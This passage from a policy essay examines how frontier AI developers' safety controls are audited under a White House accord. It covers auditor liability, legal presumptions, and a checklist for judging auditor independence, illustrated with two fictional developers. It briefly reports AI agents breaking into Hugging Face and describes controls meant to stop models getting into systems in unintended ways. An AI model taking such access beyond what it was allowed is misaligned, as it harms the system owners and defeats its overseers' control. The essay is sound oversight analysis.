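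### Suing the auditor

If Tarn instead passes the model and somebody uses it to cause an outbreak, Larkfield could sue Tarn for negligence, although their contract would probably limit Tarn's liability. People who had no contract with Tarn would find it harder to sue successfully. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for mere negligence to everyone who relied on a company's accounts. Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge, feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many states have since relaxed this rule, but mostly for people who the auditor knew would rely on its work.

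Those cases concern lost money, and judges are more sympathetic to people who were physically hurt. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. The publisher had not made or sold the shoes, but it had encouraged people to trust them. A developer that advertised Tarn's certificate could expose Tarn to similar claims.

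An SRO would probably be safer from lawsuits than Tarn, because courts generally give bodies such as FINRA immunity from damages for their regulatory work. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors much of the same protection for catastrophes. This is a problem because a private auditor chosen by its client may have little to fear except lawsuits, whereas an SRO answers to a supervisor every day.

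Fear of lawsuits could make Tarn more careful, but it could also make good firms refuse the work or fill their reports with warnings. A cap on damages would be a reasonable compromise, and Germany already caps what company auditors owe for ordinary negligence. If Tarn charged $2 million and owed at most ten times its fee for negligence, it would need $20 million of insurance. An insurer might sell that much, and would then have its own reason to check Tarn's methods. The cap should not apply to an auditor that lied or ignored a result it knew about. The victims of a pandemic would get almost nothing from $20 million, so their main claim would have to be against the developer.

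### Whether passing should protect the developer

The legal presumption that legislators dropped from California's SB 813 would have limited that claim. The injured person would have had to overcome it, which can be difficult when the company holds most of the evidence. Under the text Governor Gavin Newsom signed, a jury can hear that the model passed and decide how much weight to give that. This is close to the ordinary American rule, under which following a safety regulation is evidence of care but does not prove it.

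Supporters of a presumption can point out that audits are expensive and mostly voluntary, so developers need a reason to buy them. A presumption would also reward a careful developer over a careless one. And juries may be poor judges of whether a company should have foreseen a failure that experts missed.

The case against it starts with the developer's incentives. Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm, for which its developer would have to pay:

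0.02 × $200 million = $4 million.

A filter that prevents the harm costs $3 million a year and saves the developer $4 million in expected damages, so the developer has a reason to buy it. If a certificate halves the chance that victims win, the filter saves only $2 million, and the developer saves money by not buying it. A good auditor would refuse the certificate until the developer installed the filter, but a lenient one would grant it anyway, and the presumption would make the lenient auditor's certificate more valuable.

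The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the Food and Drug Administration's full approval of a medical device protects its maker from most state lawsuits over the design, but in 2009 it ruled that approval of a brand-name drug generally does not protect the maker from claims that its warnings were inadequate. In both cases a government agency has reviewed years of evidence against established standards. An AI certificate would come from a private firm that the developer chose and would rest on tests that experts still dispute, so California was right to drop the presumption.

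A narrower legal protection might become reasonable once officials regularly recheck audits. It could cover only the model version and risks that the auditor tested, and lapse if the developer had withheld evidence or changed the safeguards. If Larkfield's model passed a pathogen test and then gave someone dangerous medical advice, the certificate would not help Larkfield in a lawsuit over that advice.

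## Checking an auditor that the developer has hired

Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028, and no federal law requires them, so in 2027 most auditors of frontier developers will probably be firms the developers chose themselves. Outsiders can still find out a good deal about whether a particular appointment deserves trust. They should soon have six appointments to examine, because the six companies that signed the White House accord have each promised to hire an auditor by the end of 2026.

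### What the six companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers ordinary frontier models, despite its name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). On 29 September, the day of the accord, he signed an order replacing the older term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the December announcements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft had agreed in May to let the government evaluate its new models before release.

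Mascellino describes four commitments in the two-page document:

- The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
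- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The auditor examines the controls, so it could arguably confirm that a developer's monitoring software was running without ever querying the model. The report goes to a committee of the company's own board. Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

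### Hiring the auditor before writing the standards

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the task force that oversees it agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement cited by Stan. The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, had formally adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has experience supervising FINRA because he used to chair the SEC.

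| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance |

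A company could hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee would be the best body to choose the auditor, but it might not meet until the auditor has started work. Managers may therefore make the choice, and a contract they sign in December may have to leave the standards unspecified. An outsider should look at each appointment when the company announces it and again in February.

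The standards are also internal, so each company can write its own. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had met a very low standard. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly complains that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and those meetings could produce a common definition of an independent auditor.

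### Eight questions about an appointment

Journalists, investors and business customers could ask every developer the same questions. Customers have the most leverage because they can refuse to buy until they get an answer.

| Question | Document that would answer it | What its absence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | A resolution of the board committee, listing the firms it considered | The managers under audit made the choice |
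| Is the auditor competent? | The names and qualifications of the people doing the work, and an outside review of their methods | The firm is relying on its reputation in another field |
| What other business does it have with the developer? | A signed statement from both sides covering fees, investments and consulting | They have other business, or nobody checked |
| What does the audit cover and leave out? | The contract's scope, with model versions, risks and exclusions | The audit is narrower than the announcement implies |
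| What can the auditor see? | A letter listing the models, records and staff open to it | It sees only what the developer hands over |
| Can the auditor publish? | The contract's publication clause | The developer can bury a bad report |
| How can the developer dismiss it? | The termination clause, with a duty to announce any dismissal | The developer can quietly replace an auditor it dislikes |
| Who hears about a finding that the developer won't fix? | A written procedure with recipients and deadlines | The finding stays inside the company |

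A missing document proves nothing by itself. Companies keep contracts confidential out of habit, and a newly signed one may take a few weeks to publish. But a developer can release most of these terms without revealing the price or any trade secret, so refusing a request for them is more informative than simply not having published them.

The accord already provides for the body that should choose the auditor. US law makes a board committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, responsible for choosing the auditor of a listed company's accounts. A developer could have the same kind of committee choose its AI auditor, as long as the committee meets before the audit firm starts work.

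The US does not yet license AI auditors, so an outsider judging an auditor's competence needs to know about the people as well as the firm. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and evidence. She warns that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A good team would therefore have both. A certificate from a neighbouring field may be a poor substitute. For example, the American accountants' institute and the certification company AIUC have announced a service that combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The retesting is a good idea, but a firm that can do this work may have nobody who can tell whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen.

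An audit firm that helped design the developer's controls is assessing its own work when it audits them. This is the worst kind of other business for the firm to have with the developer, and it is easy to overlook. Desai singles it out as a reason to doubt a favourable report. The statement should therefore cover consulting fees as well as audit fees. It should also give the developer's share of the firm's income, because even a firm with no consulting work may depend too heavily on one client.

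The list of exclusions is the most useful part of the scope because an outsider can compare it with the accord, which covers cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as models that get into systems in unintended ways. If the audit leaves out one of these, the developer should explain who is checking it. The access letter should also show how much the auditor accepted without checking, perhaps by giving an assurance level.

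In financial auditing, a listed company that dismisses its auditor must tell the SEC within four business days and describe any disagreements between them in the last two financial years. The auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. This makes it hard for the company to disguise a dispute as a routine change of auditor. AI developers have no such duty, but they could accept one by contract.

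Financial auditing also has a precedent for handling findings that a company ignores. If a listed company's auditor finds a serious illegal act and the directors fail to deal with it, the auditor must formally report this to the board. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC. The accord's board committee could hear an AI auditor's complaint, but someone outside the company also needs to hear it if the committee sides with management.

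Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An outside auditor who heard the same concerns but could report them only to the company might also have been ignored.

### Two appointments that fit the accord

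Larkfield, the fictional developer, hires Tarn. In a one-paragraph press release, Larkfield announces that an independent external auditor will assess the monitoring controls on its chatbot. The contract is confidential. In it, Larkfield asks Tarn to confirm that the monitoring software ran throughout January, using records that Larkfield selects. Larkfield can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Neither company mentions that Tarn's consulting division helped design the software.

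Pennock, a rival that is also fictional, hires a firm called Osier and publishes the whole contract except the price. Osier will assess the controls on all of Pennock's frontier models, including those that only Pennock's staff use.

Both companies could tell the White House on 31 December that they had hired an external auditor to assess whether their controls work. To compare the appointments, an outsider could give each item two points for a good answer in a public document, one for an answer that is partial or leaves the developer in control, and none for a bad answer or a missing document.

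| Item | Larkfield and Tarn | Points | Pennock and Osier | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | No explanation | 0 | The board committee chose from four firms and published its reasons | 1 |
| Competence | Security accreditation, but no biologists | 1 | Named security staff and biologists, with outside review of their methods | 2 |
| Other business | No statement | 0 | Signed statement: no other business, and 9% of Osier's income | 2 |
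| Scope | One product named, no exclusions listed | 1 | Models, risks and exclusions listed | 2 |
| Access | No statement | 0 | Models, raw logs and staff, but not training records | 1 |
| Publication | No statement | 0 | Osier publishes its own summary and marks every redaction | 2 |
| Dismissal | No statement | 0 | Two-year term; early dismissal only for stated reasons, with public notice | 2 |
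| Unresolved findings | The board committee | 1 | The board committee, then CAISI and the public after 30 days | 2 |
| Total | | 3 of 16 | | 14 of 16 |

Pennock loses a point for choosing its own auditor, even though it chose carefully. Every company that follows the accord in the ordinary way will lose that point, because the accord leaves the hiring to the company. The outsider does not know about Tarn's consulting work but still gives Larkfield no point for that item, because the statement is missing.

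Now suppose both developers' monitoring software has the same fault. When the system is busy, it fails to record 6% of the tasks that AI agents carry out. At 50,000 tasks a day, 3,000 go unrecorded.

Tarn finds that the software ran every day in January and that the records it received are complete. It accurately reports that the control operated throughout the month. Larkfield then advertises an independent audit of its safety controls. Nobody has lied about the result, and a customer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

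Osier compares the tasks that agents started against those the software recorded, and finds that some are missing from the record. Pennock replies that the missing tasks were harmless, and the board committee agrees. Thirty days later Osier tells CAISI and publishes a short notice. Neither Osier nor CAISI can force Pennock to fix the software, but Pennock's customers now know about the fault and can decide whether to trust its agents with their systems.

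The total can be misleading. An appointment that scored zero for publication and unresolved findings but full marks for everything else would get 12 out of 16, although the public might never learn of a bad result. It is better to look at the zeros before the total, and Larkfield has five while Pennock has none.

The checklist also measures the terms of the audit rather than the quality of the work, so Osier could have excellent terms and still write a poor test. Once its first report is out, an outsider should check whether the work matched the promised scope and whether the report contains anything Pennock would have preferred to leave out. If Pennock later has a serious incident, the outsider should find out whether the audit covered that risk and, if so, why Osier missed it.

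Anthropic's existing arrangement with METR would score well on access and fairly well on publication, but badly on dismissal, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Whichever evaluator Anthropic presents as its auditor under the accord should have to answer the same eight questions.

### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Some of the most detailed criticism of the accord comes from people who sell audits. Desai, whose firm Schellman provides accredited AI assurance, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. She warns that two developers could meet the accord's terms with assessments that differ greatly in rigour, as Larkfield and Pennock do.

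*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also asks for rules on auditors. It argues that a credible market protects the public and protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less work.

Both firms could gain from such rules, since established auditors could prove their qualifications more easily than newcomers, but the problem they describe is real. If Osier needs two months and Tarn needs a week, Tarn can charge much less, and a developer that wants only to meet the deadline has little reason to pay for Osier.

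Their commercial interest matters more in writing the rules. A requirement for formal accreditation in security auditing might suit large assurance firms and exclude a small non-profit that has spent years testing frontier models. Desai asks for accreditation only "where appropriate", which leaves room for specialists. She also wants the cost to stay low enough for smaller developers. A sensible policy would let a team prove its competence in several ways but apply the same conflict-of-interest rules to everyone.

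### Whether a voluntary start leads anywhere

The companies present the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, which generally prefers self-regulation to government control.

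The best argument for starting this way is that auditors need practice. Six paying clients would give firms a reason to hire biologists, write contracts and discover which records they need. Illinois developers could then choose from more experienced auditors in 2028, and Congress would have real contracts to study before it wrote a law. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Amodei published principles for AI legislation in November, so at least one signatory wants that to happen.

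Critics reply that the accord has no penalties and nobody to enforce it. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

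Turning a promise into law also looks difficult at present. Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that agreement in Congress was "elusive". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A voluntary scheme can even delay regulation, as the US broadcasters' code did when the FCC twice decided that the code made official rules unnecessary.

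The accord will probably create some auditing capacity, as its defenders say, but the contracts will determine what kind. If most of the six appointments resemble Pennock's, Congress will have something worth copying. If they resemble Larkfield's, the auditing firms will mainly learn to write narrow, confidential reports, and developers will have a reason to resist anything stricter.

Existing law gives the promises a little force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and securities law punishes misleading statements to investors, which matters more to Anthropic now that it is preparing to go public. A developer that advertised a broad, independent audit but bought a narrow one from its own consultant could face legal action on either ground. But these laws mostly punish misleading claims, so a developer that announces only that it has hired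 an auditor runs little risk.
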